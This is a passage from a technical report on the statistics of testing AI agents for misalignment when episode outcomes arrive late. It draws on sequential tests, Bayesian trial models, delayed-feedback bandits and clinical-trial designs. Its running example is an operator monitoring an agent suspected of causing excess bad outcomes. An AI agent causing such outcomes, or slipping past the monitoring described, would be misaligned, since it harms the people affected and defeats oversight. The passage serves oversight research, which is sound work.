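With w = 100c and h = 1,000c, the launch rate drops from 7.7 episodes a day to 0.55. The average test takes 189 days instead of 97, but the operator launches 103 episodes instead of 751 and can expect about 21 bad outcomes instead of 150. The batch of 101 episodes is still the better choice with these values, because it finishes in 90 days and causes about 20 bad outcomes.

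When a bad outcome costs more, the batch is no longer the cheapest option. The table above still applies if w/(c + 0.20h) replaces "cost of a day, in episodes". With w = 100c, the third row applies when a bad outcome costs 5,000c, and two cohorts are cheapest. The fourth row applies when it costs 50,000c, and slow, steady launching is cheapest. The more harm a bad outcome does, the more the operator gains by seeing some results before launching more episodes.

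During the test, the operator doesn't know whether the agent is aligned. If π is the probability that it is, the expected rate of bad outcomes is 0.20 − 0.10π, which only doubles as π falls from one to zero. If the operator counts every bad outcome, growing suspicion therefore changes the best launch rate by a factor of at most √2. But the work would otherwise go to a replacement agent, which may also have bad outcomes in 10% of episodes. If the operator counts only the excess over that 10%, the expected harm of an episode is 0.10h(1 − π), which is zero for an agent known to be aligned and grows in proportion to the probability of misalignment. The operator then has much more reason to slow down as bad results accumulate.

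### A Bayesian model of when to stop

A test design can also be chosen by its costs and benefits instead of its error rates. *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) values a clinical trial by the benefit of the final choice of treatment minus the cost of the trial. Patients enter in pairs, with one given the new treatment and the other the standard one. Each pair costs c, and its result is the difference in benefit, expressed in money. The experimenter starts with a normal prior distribution for the unknown average difference, W. After the trial, P patients receive whichever treatment looks better. The trial's value can also include the benefit or harm to patients in it, much as the agent's operator can count bad outcomes during the test.

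Chick and colleagues divide the trial into three stages. In stage I, the experimenter recruits without seeing any outcomes. In stage II, outcomes arrive and the experimenter updates the estimate of W while still recruiting. In stage III, recruitment has ended and the experimenter waits for the pending outcomes before choosing a treatment. Chick and colleagues measure the delay, τ, as the number of pairs recruited while one outcome is outstanding, which equals λd. If the agent test launches one episode a day, up to a maximum of 101, stage I would cover the first 90 launches, and results could influence only the remaining 11.

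Before each new pair, the stopping rule in stage II compares the value of stopping now with the value of continuing. The value of stopping includes what the pending outcomes are likely to reveal. The value of continuing is that of paying c for one more pair, seeing the next outcome and making the best choice from then on. Recruitment stops as soon as the value of stopping is larger. Computing the value of continuing requires dynamic programming, working backwards from the largest permitted sample.

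Pending outcomes reduce the value of recruiting more pairs. If the prior carries as much information as n₀ pairs, the results from u pairs remove a fraction u/(n₀ + u) of the initial variance of W. Chick and colleagues give an example with n₀ = 100, a delay of 1,000 pairs and a maximum of 2,000. Once their results arrive, the 1,000 pairs recruited before the first outcome will have removed 91% of the variance, and another 1,000 pairs would raise that to only 95%.

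The best design in this illustration depends on the prior estimate of W. If the estimate is far from zero, one treatment already looks better and no trial is worth its cost. At intermediate values, the experimenter should recruit a fixed number of pairs and stop recruiting before any outcome arrives. A sequential trial is best only when the estimate is close to zero. When Chick and colleagues halved the recruitment rate, which cuts the number of pairs recruited during the delay from 1,000 to 500, the intermediate range disappeared.

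The model was also applied to a trial of drug-coated stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries. The actual trial recruited 529 pairs of patients in seven months and followed each patient for a year, so recruitment ended before the first one-year outcome arrived. The calculation assumes the same recruitment rate (907 pairs a year), a cost of $200 per pair, two million future patients and a maximum of 2,000 pairs. If the two treatments look about equal beforehand, the sequential design is worth about $20 million more than a fixed design with the trial's actual sample size, and about $10 million more than the best fixed design. In at most 3% of simulated trials, the outcomes still pending when recruitment stopped reversed the choice of treatment indicated at that point.

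Where the sequential design has its largest advantage, its average sample is about as big as those of the fixed designs or bigger, so those gains don't come from smaller trials. Continuing is worthwhile whenever the result is still in doubt, because the result affects two million patients and each pair costs only $200. The test in the running example instead aims to use as few episodes as possible for given error rates.

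Chick and colleagues tried lower recruitment rates of 680 and 453 pairs a year with the same one-year delay. The sequential design's advantage over the best fixed design grew because fewer pending patients made the interim results more useful, but its total value fell. Similarly, an operator who slows an agent's launches only to make a sequential test look efficient could reduce the test's total value.

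Most of these solutions are numerical, but Gapeev (2020), in *On the problems of sequential statistical inference for Wiener processes*, derives exact formulas for the stopping boundaries in a simpler case with a constant delay. The paper models observations as a continuous random process, which can approximate the SPRT's running total when each result changes it only slightly. The model has no launch rate to choose, so the results apply to when to stop, not to how many episodes to have pending.

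### What the models take as known

All these calculations need a description of the delay. Ehrenfeld assumes that the experimenter knows its distribution and average, and the trial models use a fixed delay. Ehrenfeld also assumes independent results and two exact hypotheses, like the 10% and 20% in the agent test. Chick and colleagues allow any value of W but need a prior distribution for it, a constant recruitment rate and complete follow-up of every patient. Their basic version also assumes that the variance of the results is known. They relax this assumption by using a rule that approximates the value of continuing, which slightly reduces the sequential design's advantage.

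In the model of Chick and colleagues, the experimenter can't restart recruitment after stopping it and must wait for every pending outcome before making the final choice. But an operator who suspects an agent would probably withdraw it first and read the late results afterwards. The model also leaves out early measurements that correlate with the final outcome.

Monetary values for outcomes are harder to obtain. British health authorities value a year of life in full health at £20,000 to £30,000, which lets trial designers convert outcomes into money. But an operator testing an agent has to estimate h instead, and the agent's past record may be a poor guide if a misaligned agent's bad outcomes are worse as well as more frequent.

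Small errors in the prices matter little. The best steady launch rate depends on the square roots of the prices, so an operator who overestimates the cost of delay fourfold launches at twice the best rate. In the example with w = 100c and no harm, this raises the total cost by about 3%. If harm makes up most of an episode's cost, underestimating the harm a hundredfold makes the launch rate ten times too high and leaves ten times as many episodes pending when the test stops.

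## Mathematical results on bandits with delayed feedback

The models above concern one agent and one decision about it. An operator may instead have to assign each new episode to one of several versions of an agent, which have different underlying models or instructions. With a 90-day lag, the operator makes many of these choices before learning how the first one turned out.

Bandit theory calls each choice a round and measures delay in rounds. The delay, τ, is the number of choices the operator makes between launching an episode and seeing its outcome, so ten launches a day and a lag of 90 days give τ = 900. A version's gap, Δ, is its rate of bad outcomes minus the best version's rate. Expected regret is the sum, over all versions, of the gap times the expected number of episodes that version receives. Most of the examples below use two versions with bad outcomes in 10% and 20% of episodes,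 so the worse version has a gap of 0.1.

### Choosing a version while results are pending

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives each version a score and launches the version with the highest score. In the common form known as UCB1, the score is

share of good outcomes so far + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the number of the current round and s is the number of results received for that version. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large when a version has few results, so the operator tries every version several times before favouring the one with the best record.

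Suppose the operator has ten results for each of two versions, with nine good outcomes for version A and eight for version B. The bonuses are equal, so A has the higher score. The operator then launches ten episodes a day and receives no new results for 90 days. Neither version's share of good outcomes changes and the bonuses remain equal, so all 900 episodes go to A. If A is actually the worse version, that adds 90 bad outcomes.

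Under Thompson sampling, the operator keeps a probability distribution for each version's rate of good outcomes, draws one value at random from each and launches the version with the higher value. If both distributions start out uniform, A has the higher draw about 71% of the time after the results above. The distributions stay the same for 90 days, but the draws vary, so about 636 episodes go to A and 264 to B. This adds about 64 bad outcomes if A is the worse version and 26 if B is, compared with 90 and zero under the UCB rule.

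Wu and Wager (2022) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* that Thompson sampling needs no modification to cope with delay, assuming that delays don't depend on outcomes. The operator updates the distributions whenever a result arrives, and a fixed delay increases the regret bound by an amount proportional to its length. In simulations with 20 options, a delay of 250 rounds and 20,000 rounds in total, Thompson sampling had much lower regret than UCB1. Its advantage grew with the delay.

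Repeating one choice can do more harm when there are many versions. Once results for the repeated version begin to arrive, its bonus shrinks and another version with fewer results gets the highest score. The operator then repeats that version until its results arrive τ rounds later, and may go through all K versions this way. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that a UCB rule can therefore have regret of order K × τ. With one good version, four worse ones and a delay of 900 rounds, the four worse versions could each receive about 900 episodes, which would add about 360 bad outcomes in total.

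They recommend successive elimination, in which the operator gives every remaining version the same number of episodes and drops a version once the evidence against it is strong enough. Because the versions are tested in parallel, their results arrive together. With a delay of τ rounds, collecting m results for each of K versions takes about Km + τ rounds, compared with as many as K(m + τ) under a UCB rule. If the delay is 900 rounds, collecting 100 results for each of five versions takes about 1,400 rounds, compared with up to 5,000 under UCB. At ten launches a day, that is 140 days compared with up to 500. In their simulations with 20 options, UCB did better without delay, but successive elimination did better once the delay passed around 200 rounds.

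### Why delay adds to regret when outcomes are random

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the extra regret from delay need not grow as the operator launches more episodes. The proof converts any bandit method designed for immediate results into one that tolerates delay.

In their conversion, the operator keeps a queue of unused results for each version. When the method chooses version A and A's queue contains a result, the operator gives the method that result and moves on to its next choice without launching anything. If the queue is empty, the operator launches A in every round until a result for A arrives. The method therefore receives a result after each choice, as it would without delay.

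The conversion works because the outcomes of A are independent draws from one distribution, so an old result of A is as informative as one from the latest launch. It also requires that delays be unrelated to outcomes.

The conversion costs only the extra launches. The operator launches A only when its queue is empty, which means that the method has already used every result of A that has arrived. Any launches of A beyond those the method chose are therefore still pending. Their number can't exceed G, the largest number of A's episodes pending at any one time. Adding up over all versions gives

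regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum of Δ × G,

with expected values throughout. For two versions with a gap of 0.1, at most 900 episodes of the worse version are pending at once, so the delay adds at most 90 bad outcomes, whether the operator continues for one year or for ten.

The bound also covers delays of varying length. If the delays are independent and average 900 rounds, the expected maximum number of pending episodes over 10,000 rounds is at most about 1,100 under Joulani and colleagues' formula, even though single delays can be far longer than the average.

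They also proved that the operator can use UCB1 without queues, simply by computing the scores from the results received so far. With one worse version, regret over n rounds is then at most

8 ln(n)/Δ + 3.5Δ + ΔG.

At ten launches a day, n is 3,650 after a year, and the bound is about 747 extra bad outcomes. Giving every episode to the worse version would add only 365. The bound doesn't fall below this worst case until about 8,100 episodes, which takes more than two years. The bound shows how regret depends on the delay, but it is a poor forecast of the actual regret.

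### Outcomes that follow no fixed distribution

A version's rate of bad outcomes may change over time, for example because the market changes. The adversarial model allows for this by making no assumption about how outcomes arise. Regret is then the difference between the operator's total and that of the single version that would have done best over the same episodes.

In this model the queues no longer work, because a result from March may give no information about a launch in June. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the method in parallel. After a copy chooses a version, the operator doesn't use that copy again until the outcome arrives. If every existing copy is waiting for an outcome, the operator starts a new one. Each copy therefore has the outcome of its last choice before it makes the next, but it makes only a fraction of the choices.

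A fixed delay of τ rounds requires τ + 1 copies. If one copy has regret of at most f(n) over n rounds, the copies together have at most

(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)).

For many methods, f grows with the square root of n, so the total is √(τ + 1) times the regret without delay. With τ = 900, the factor is about 30. The operator would need 901 copies of the method, and in a year with ten launches a day, each copy would make only about four choices. The paper gave no proof that delay must increase a bandit method's regret this much, and later methods reduced the factor.

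These methods use a single learner that accepts results late. In the best known, Exp3, the operator gives every version a weight and chooses versions at random, with probabilities based on the weights. When a bad outcome arrives, the operator lowers the weight of the version responsible. The reduction is larger if that version was unlikely to be chosen at launch, to make up for how seldom it gets an episode. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) gives a regret bound of order √((K + τ)T ln K) over T rounds when every delay is τ. The delay is added to the number of versions, instead of multiplying it as in the bound for parallel copies. At a delay of 900 rounds, and leaving out constants, this bound is lower than the one for parallel copies by a factor of 1.4 with two versions and 4.4 with 20.

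Thune and colleagues extended the result to unequal delays. Their bound is of order √((KT + D) ln K), where D is the sum of all the episodes' delays in rounds. The operator can ignore results that take longer than some threshold, each of which adds at most one bad outcome, so that a few extremely late results don't ruin the guarantee. The bound assumes that outcomes and delays don't respond to the operator's choices. The operator must also know T and D in advance or, in another version of the method, learn each episode's delay when launching it. An operator whose contracts have a fixed audit date could know the delay at launch.

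The constants are again large. For two versions and a fixed delay of 900 rounds, the guarantee is no better than the worst possible result, one extra bad outcome per episode, until about 7,500 episodes have run. At ten launches a day, that takes about two years.

An operator often doesn't know whether outcomes follow a fixed distribution. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) gives a method with guarantees whether or not the distribution is fixed, but if delays vary, the operator has to know the longest one in advance. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement and comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible bounds in each case.

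Their method starts as successive elimination, except that the operator still gives rejected versions an occasional episode, in case they improve, and checks whether all the results still look like draws from fixed distributions. If they don't, the operator switches permanently to a method for the adversarial model, where regret is of order √(KT) + √D, apart from logarithmic factors. If the results are draws from fixed distributions, the delay adds only a term of the order of the average gap times the largest number of pending episodes. The average includes the best version, whose gap is zero, so it is 0.05 in the two-version example. The result still assumes that delays follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the operator's choices, and the operator has to set the total number of rounds in advance.

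In two recent papers, delay also adds a separate term to the regret in problems with many related options. In *linear* bandits, each option's average result is a linear function of known features, such as an agent's settings. If delays are unrelated to outcomes, the added regret is proportional to the largest average delay and doesn't grow with the number of features, according to *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026). For settings that vary continuously, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives an added term of order √D in an adversarial model where the loss is a convex function of the settings.

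### From rounds to days

These bounds measure delay in rounds rather than days. If the operator launches λ episodes per day, a lag of d days is a delay of λd rounds, so the same 90-day lag spans more rounds when the operator launches faster. The next table shows this effect for 3,650 episodes and two versions with a gap of 0.1. It counts only the extra bad outcomes from choices made before the first result arrives.

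| Launches a day | Time to launch all 3,650 | Choices made blind | Extra bad outcomes, even split | Extra bad outcomes, all to the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 90 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 year | 900 | 45 | 90 |
| 40 | 91 days | 3,600 | 180 | 360 |
| 100 | 37 days | 3,650 | 183 | 365 |

No rule can avoid this regret without earlier information about the versions. Suppose the operator launches ten episodes a day and assigns a share x of the first 900 to version A. This adds 90(1 − x) bad outcomes if A is the better version and 90x if B is. These average 45 for every x, so at least one is 45 or more. Lancewicki and colleagues use this argument to prove that some regret from delay is unavoidable. The delay term in the bound of Schlisselberg and colleagues is also 45 (0.05 × 900), ignoring constants. The delay term in the bound of Joulani and colleagues is 90, the number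 of bad outcomes added if all 900 episodes go to the worse version.

For a fixed number of episodes in the adversarial model, the total delay D is about λdT, so doubling the launch rate raises the √D term by a factor of about 1.4. With random outcomes, doubling the launch rate doubles the delay term. Both terms are smallest when the operator launches episodes very slowly, because regret does not count elapsed time.

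An operator who wants to finish the work has to add that price, as in the earlier cost calculations. Suppose each day costs w and each bad outcome costs h. With T episodes to launch and an even split of the blind choices, the time and the blind choices together cost about

wT/λ + 0.05hλd,

which is lowest at λ = √(wT/(0.05hd)). If a day costs as much as one bad outcome, the best rate for 3,650 episodes is about 28 a day. Launching them then takes about 128 days, and the blind choices add about 128 bad outcomes. The calculation ignores any mistakes the operator makes after results start to arrive.

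Launching episodes in cohorts also limits how many are pending. If the operator launches 50 episodes and waits for all their outcomes before launching more, at most 50 are pending at once, however long the lag. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) treats each result in a batch as delayed until the batch ends, so bounds for delayed results also apply to batches. It uses this reduction for problems where the learner receives more information than a bandit does, such as how every option would have performed.

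### Finding the best version

Sometimes the operator only wants to know which version is best, a problem known as *best-arm identification*. In the fixed-confidence form, which *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) analyses, the operator sets a maximum probability of choosing the wrong version and tries to decide in as few episodes as possible. In the fixed-budget form, the operator sets the number of episodes and tries to minimise the probability of error.

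The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two versions' rates of bad outcomes, as *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) explains. If the rates are 10% and 20%, an operator who gives each version 68 episodes and picks the one with fewer bad outcomes has about a 5% chance of picking the wrong one, by a normal approximation. If the rates were 15% and 20%, the same chance of error would require about 620 episodes in total instead of 136.

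Grover, Markov and colleagues (2018), in *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback*, studied how long it takes to identify the best option when the result of every trial is delayed. One of their applications was finding a way to charge batteries quickly without shortening their lives, where a single trial can take months. They used a racing method, which gives the surviving options equal numbers of trials and drops an option when its upper confidence limit is below the leader's lower confidence limit. They focused on trials that provide measurements before they end, but their analysis also covers trials that don't.

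If the operator can run only one trial at a time, the bound on total time is the bound on the number of trials multiplied by the longest possible delay. For the 136 episodes above, that is 136 × 90 = 12,240 days, or more than 33 years. Grover and colleagues suggest, based on combining their analysis with an earlier one, that running b trials in parallel should reduce the bound by a factor of b. Running ten trials at a time would cut the time to about 1,260 days, and running 68 would cut it to 180. If all 136 run at once, the operator has every outcome after 90 days, and capacity for more trials saves no more time. The number of parallel trials also determines the launch rate, since running b trials at a time, each taking 90 days, allows b/90 launches a day.

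Parallel trials also help in racing, because a finished trial can provide enough evidence to drop an option whose other trials are still running. The operator can then stop those trials, if possible, and reuse their places.

Identifying the better version first can also reduce regret when the work can wait. Suppose the operator launches the 136 episodes at once, waits 90 days and then gives the other 3,514 of a year's 3,650 episodes to the winner. The comparison adds 6.8 bad outcomes and the 5% chance of a wrong choice adds 17.6 on average, about 24 in total. An operator who instead launches ten episodes a day from the start can't guarantee fewer than 45 extra bad outcomes from the choices made before the first results arrive. However, the operator who waits finishes about two and a half months later.

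### What low regret leaves open

Regret compares each version with the best one available, so it can't show whether any version is aligned. If two misaligned versions both have bad outcomes in 20% of episodes, regret is zero however the operator chooses between them. Determining whether an agent's rate of bad outcomes is 10% or 20%, as in the running example, requires a comparison with a fixed standard.

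A bound on expected regret doesn't determine error rates either. An average regret of 20 over 3,650 episodes, with a gap of 0.1 between the versions, could mean that every run gives 200 episodes to the worse version and still ends up with the better one. It could also mean that about one run in 18 (5.5%) gives every episode to the worse version and ends up with it, while the other runs never use it.

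Regret bounds also don't set a date for a decision. A UCB rule never stops, and the operator keeps trying the worse version from time to time. The operator can run the SPRT on one version's results to reach a verdict on it, but the bandit rule then controls how quickly those results accumulate. If a misaligned version with a poor record receives only one of the ten episodes launched each day, instead of all ten, the SPRT's average time to detect it rises from 95 days to 144.

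## Numerical studies of clinical trial designs with pending outcomes

Clinical trials are the best-studied case of testing with pending outcomes. Enrolment often continues while earlier patients' outcomes are months away. Statisticians set the error rates, maximum sample size and schedule of analyses in advance, so they can calculate how a design will perform before anyone enrols. But most of the literature on adaptive designs overlooks the delay, as *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure* points out.

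Most of the studies below concern group sequential tests with two to five planned analyses, including the last. At each analysis, the statistician calculates Z, the difference between the two treatments' average outcomes divided by its standard error. With a single analysis and a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the new treatment counts as better if Z reaches a boundary of 1.96. Repeated analyses make it more likely that Z will be high by chance at least once, so early boundaries are usually higher. A Pocock design has nearly the same boundary at every analysis, while an O'Brien–Fleming design has a very high boundary at first and a lower one later. Many designs also stop the trial for futility if Z falls to a lower boundary, because the new treatment is then unlikely to prove better.

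Late outcomes can contradict the decision to stop a trial early. Hampson and Jennison give the example of a cholesterol trial that stops when the test statistic Z is 2.4, just above a boundary of 2.3. About 16 patients are still waiting for their four-week measurement, and their results bring Z down to 2.1, so it is unclear whether the trial has succeeded. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* describes the same difficulty in a trial where doctors wait about three months to see whether a tumour responds.

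An older method, the deletion method, recalculates the boundary as if the analysis that stopped the trial had never taken place. The treatment then has to pass two tests, one before the late outcomes arrive and one after. When few outcomes are pending, the method detects fewer effective treatments than a test that ignores the late outcomes.

### Stopping enrolment first and deciding later

Hampson and Jennison plan for the late outcomes from the start. Their test separates the decision to stop enrolling from the decision about the treatment:

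1. At each planned analysis, calculate Z from the outcomes observed so far.
2. If Z is between a lower and an upper boundary, continue enrolling until the next analysis.
3. If Z reaches either boundary, stop enrolling permanently and wait for every pending outcome.
4. Recalculate Z from all the outcomes and compare it with a single decision value. Declare the treatment better if Z is at or above that value, and not better if it is below.

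In Hampson and Jennison's cholesterol design, the decision values at the first two analyses are well below the upper boundaries, so the evidence can weaken a little after enrolment stops without changing the conclusion. They find the best boundaries by computer, working backwards from the last analysis with a penalty for each kind of error and for each patient. They adjust the error penalties until the test has the required error rates.

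For the cholesterol trial, a fixed-sample test needs 86 patients. The sequential design enrols four a week up to a maximum of 96, with analyses after 28 and 54 outcomes. Outcomes take four weeks, so 44 patients have enrolled by the first analysis and 70 by the second. The design enrols 68.6 patients on average over a range of possible treatment effects. At an effect where it saves the fewest patients, the average is 77.6, compared with 69.7 if outcomes were immediate.

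The same procedure applies to the running example. Suppose the operator launches an episode every two days and analyses the results after 50 outcomes and again after 101. As in the earlier two-cohort test, the operator stops launching after the first analysis if at least 11 or at most four outcomes are bad. The 50th outcome arrives on day 188, when 45 other episodes are pending. If the operator stops launching and waits for these, the decision comes on day 278 with 95 episodes. If the first analysis is inconclusive, the test ends on day 290 with 101 episodes. Stopping early therefore saves only six episodes and 12 days.

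Deciding on day 188 without the pending outcomes would save 102 days and barely change the error rates. If the operator waits and declares the agent misaligned at 15 or more bad outcomes out of 95, the whole test has a false alarm rate of 4.4% and a miss rate of 11.9%. If the operator decides immediately, the rates are 4.5% and 12.1%.

### How delay reduces the saving in patients

With immediate outcomes, Hampson and Jennison's best designs reduce the average sample size, compared with a fixed-sample test, by 23.5% with two analyses, 29.6% with three and 33.7% with five. These figures are averages over possible effects centred halfway between no benefit and the benefit the trial aims to detect. The savings fall by about half as the delay ratio, r, rises from zero to 0.25.

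The next table gives the average sample size with three analyses, as a percentage of the fixed sample size. The last column is for a standard design intended for immediate outcomes. Its sample size includes patients whose outcomes are pending, but the analysis leaves out their results.

| Delay ratio r | Best design for delayed outcomes | Standard design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.1 | 77.7% | 78.2% |
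| 0.2 | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 88.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 99.2% |

The saving shrinks partly because more patients have enrolled by the first analysis. With immediate outcomes and three equally spaced analyses, a trial can stop after enrolling a third of its maximum sample. At r = 0.3, Hampson and Jennison's schedule puts the first analysis at the point when 53% of the maximum sample has enrolled, so no stopping rule can save more than 47%.

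The timing of the first analysis therefore matters. With two analyses and r = 0.2, the average sample is smallest, at 86.9% of the fixed sample, when the first analysis takes place once the observed outcomes carry 42.5% of the information in a fixed-sample test. The average rises to 98.7% if the first analysis takes place at 10% of that information, when the evidence rarely justifies stopping, and to 95.0% at 70%, when few patients are left to recruit.

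Letting the results determine the size of the second group lowers the average sample only from 86.9% to 86.8% when the first analysis happens at the best time. *Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay on the Efficiency of Sample Size Re-Estimation* reports that delayed outcomes can also cause a trial that revises its sample size to enroll more patients than it needs.

### How often late outcomes reverse a decision

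Pending patients add to the sample but rarely change the conclusion. In Hampson and Jennison's two-analysis design at r = 0.3, late outcomes correct a mistaken stop in 0.4% of trials of an ineffective treatment and 1.2% of trials of an effective one. They overturn a correct stop in 0.2% of trials of an ineffective treatment and 0.5% of trials of an effective one. At r = 0.1, all four probabilities are below 0.1%.

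Reversals are much more likely when the first analysis ends exactly on a boundary. Suppose Z has just reached the upper boundary. If the treatment is ineffective, late outcomes reverse the apparent success 12% of the time at r = 0.1, 54% at r = 0.3 and 79% at r = 0.5. If the treatment is effective, they wrongly reverse the result only 4% of the time at r = 0.3 and 6% at r = 0.5.

The agent test has a similar pattern. If exactly 11 of the first 50 outcomes are bad, the alarm stands only if at least four of the 45 pending outcomes are bad. The probability of fewer than four is 33% for an aligned agent and 1.3% for a misaligned one. Over all possible runs, however, each kind of reversal has a probability below 0.5%. An operator therefore has good reason to wait for the pending outcomes if the alarm is borderline, but almost none if 16 of the 50 outcomes are bad.

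### Whether the more complex designs are worth using

*Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* (Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs, each with two analyses and at most 200 patients per treatment. One was a standard design that ignores late outcomes, and another was Hampson and Jennison's. The third, a "repeated rejection" design, declares success after an early stop only if the first analysis and the later one with all the outcomes are both favourable.

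In one case, the first analysis used outcomes from 40% of the maximum sample while another 20% were pending. For a treatment effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the three designs detected the benefit with probability 0.878, 0.889 and 0.882. The standard design and Hampson and Jennison's had the same average sample size because Schüürhuis and colleagues gave them the same boundaries for stopping enrolment. In a fixed-sample test, raising the detection probability from 0.878 to 0.889 would take about 4% more patients, so the late outcomes help only slightly.

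The repeated rejection design can change the sample size more. With 30% of outcomes observed and 30% pending, the average sample size was 324 patients instead of 345 when the treatment worked, but 292 instead of 271 when it was slightly harmful. These results are for Pocock-type boundaries. The differences were smaller with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. In an agent test set up to detect misalignment, this design would stop sooner with a misaligned agent and later with an aligned one.

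Schüürhuis and colleagues conclude that the overall gains are limited and that the choice can rest on practical convenience. This fits Hampson and Jennison's results for short delays. At r = 0.2, using the late outcomes lowers the average sample size from 86.0% to 84.5% of the fixed sample size if the analyses are equally spaced in both designs. The gain is larger at r = 0.4, where the average falls from 99.2% to 93.6%, but Schüürhuis and colleagues did not study pending shares above 30%.

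The European Medicines Agency requires trials to use all patients' data, so convenience is not the only consideration in medicine. Software has also made the calculations easier. Schüürhuis and colleagues used an existing package, and *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements* (2025) provides another, with methods for calculating valid p-values and confidence intervals.

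### Saving days instead of patients

In Hampson and Jennison's earlier stroke-like example, the sequential design saves 124 days on average, almost as many as with immediate outcomes. But the delay ratio in that example is 0.3, and the table above shows that at this ratio a design with three analyses reduces the number of patients by only 12%, compared with nearly 30% when outcomes are immediate.

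To save that much time, the statistician must be able to decide without waiting for the pending outcomes. The first analysis takes place on day 176, when 176 patients have enrolled but only 56 have outcomes. Waiting for the other 120 would postpone the decision to day 296. Hampson and Jennison therefore add a second pair of boundaries for designs in which speed matters. If the evidence is very strong, the trial stops and the statistician decides immediately. If it is fairly strong, enrolment stops but the statistician waits for the pending outcomes before deciding. If it is weak, enrolment continues.

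When few patients are pending, the best design never stops at the first analysis just to wait for their outcomes, which would add too little information. As r rises, waiting is best over a wider range of evidence.

A quarter of the 120-day delay in this example comes from cleaning the data. Such administrative delays reduce a sequential design's advantage just as much as slow outcomes do. An operator who receives audit results on day 90 but takes another month to score them also has a 120-day lag, and could shorten it by scoring faster, without changing the agent's task.

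### Standard designs with different numbers of analyses

Mukherjee and colleagues examined standard group sequential designs, on the grounds that trial designers rarely use Hampson and Jennison's method. Their main calculations assume 24 months of enrolment and a treatment that works as well as hoped. A fixed-sample trial would need 137 patients. The next table gives the average number of patients the sequential designs would enrol, including those whose outcomes are still pending.

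| Number of analyses | No delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 | 116 | 125 | 145 |
| 3 | 99 | 114 | 128 | 147 |
| 4 | 96 | 114 | 133 | 159 |
| 5 | 95 | 116 | 137 | 168 |

When outcomes are immediate, the design with five analyses enrols the fewest patients. With a six-month delay, the design with two analyses enrols the fewest, and the one with five saves almost nothing compared with the fixed-sample trial. With a 12-month delay, every sequential design enrols more patients than the fixed-sample trial. A sequential design can enrol more because its maximum sample is larger, ranging from 145 patients with two analyses to 185 with five.

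Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that at least half the saving disappears once the delay exceeds a quarter of the enrolment period. In their figures, a delay of exactly a quarter already removes 63%, 78%, 89% and 99% of the saving for two, three, four and five analyses. These losses are larger than those Hampson and Jennison report, partly because the designs make no use of the late outcomes. Another reason is that Mukherjee and colleagues calculate the loss only for an effective treatment, when the trial is likely to stop early with many outcomes still pending.

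The calculations assume steady enrolment. If enrolment speeds up throughout the trial, as it may when new hospitals join, more patients are pending at the later analyses. With three analyses and a six-month delay, the loss rises from 78% to 105%. An operator who launches episodes at an increasing rate would have the same problem.

Holding the analyses later reduces the average sample size in some designs but not in others. With four analyses and a six-month delay, moving the first three from 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum sample to 40%, 60% and 80% reduces the average from 133 patients to 126. With three analyses, moving the first two from a third and two-thirds of the maximum to 50% and 75% doesn't change the average when the delay is six months. When the delay is nine months, it reduces the average from 141 to 138, which is still more than the 137 patients in a fixed-sample design.

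The benefit of later analyses also depends on the futility rule. The designs above stop a trial for futility if the new treatment looks no better than the old one. An early analysis can then mistakenly end a trial of an effective treatment, so the design needs a larger maximum sample to keep its power. When Mukherjee and colleagues used symmetric boundaries, which almost never stop a trial of an effective treatment for futility, later analyses increased the loss from delay.

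They also applied their method to a schizophrenia trial that planned to enrol 220 patients in seven months and measure each patient's outcome six months after enrolment. The trial's registration does not give the number of analyses, so they assumed three, with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which best matched the planned sample. The first analysis would use 74 outcomes. By then the other 146 patients would have enrolled, bringing the total to 220, six more than a fixed-sample trial would need. The sequential trial would still finish sooner, after 11.3 months instead of 12.8, by the earlier duration formula (the delay plus the time to enrol the expected sample).

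Trials that compare several treatments with one control suffer similar losses. In *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials*, Mukherjee and Wason (2025) found that more than half the saving typically disappears when the delay exceeds a third of the enrolment period. They describe a trial with three new treatments and a control, in which 800 patients could enrol over two years and outcomes take one year. The first analysis uses 200 outcomes, but 600 patients have enrolled by then. If two treatments fail at that analysis and the third needs only two more analyses, the trial has 600 patients instead of the 400 it would have with immediate outcomes. An operator testing three new versions of an agent against the current one would have the same difficulty, because a dropped version's pending episodes have already started.

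### Pausing or continuing enrolment

A trial that pauses enrolment before each analysis keeps the full saving in patients but may have to wait out the outcome delay more than once. The next table shows both options for Mukherjee and colleagues' design with three analyses and a six-month delay, assuming that enrolment restarts immediately at its previous rate of about 6.5 patients a month.

| Design | Average patients | Average duration |
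|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 137 | 27.1 months |
| Three analyses, pausing | 99 | 26.7 months |
| Three analyses, continuing | 128 | 21.2 months |

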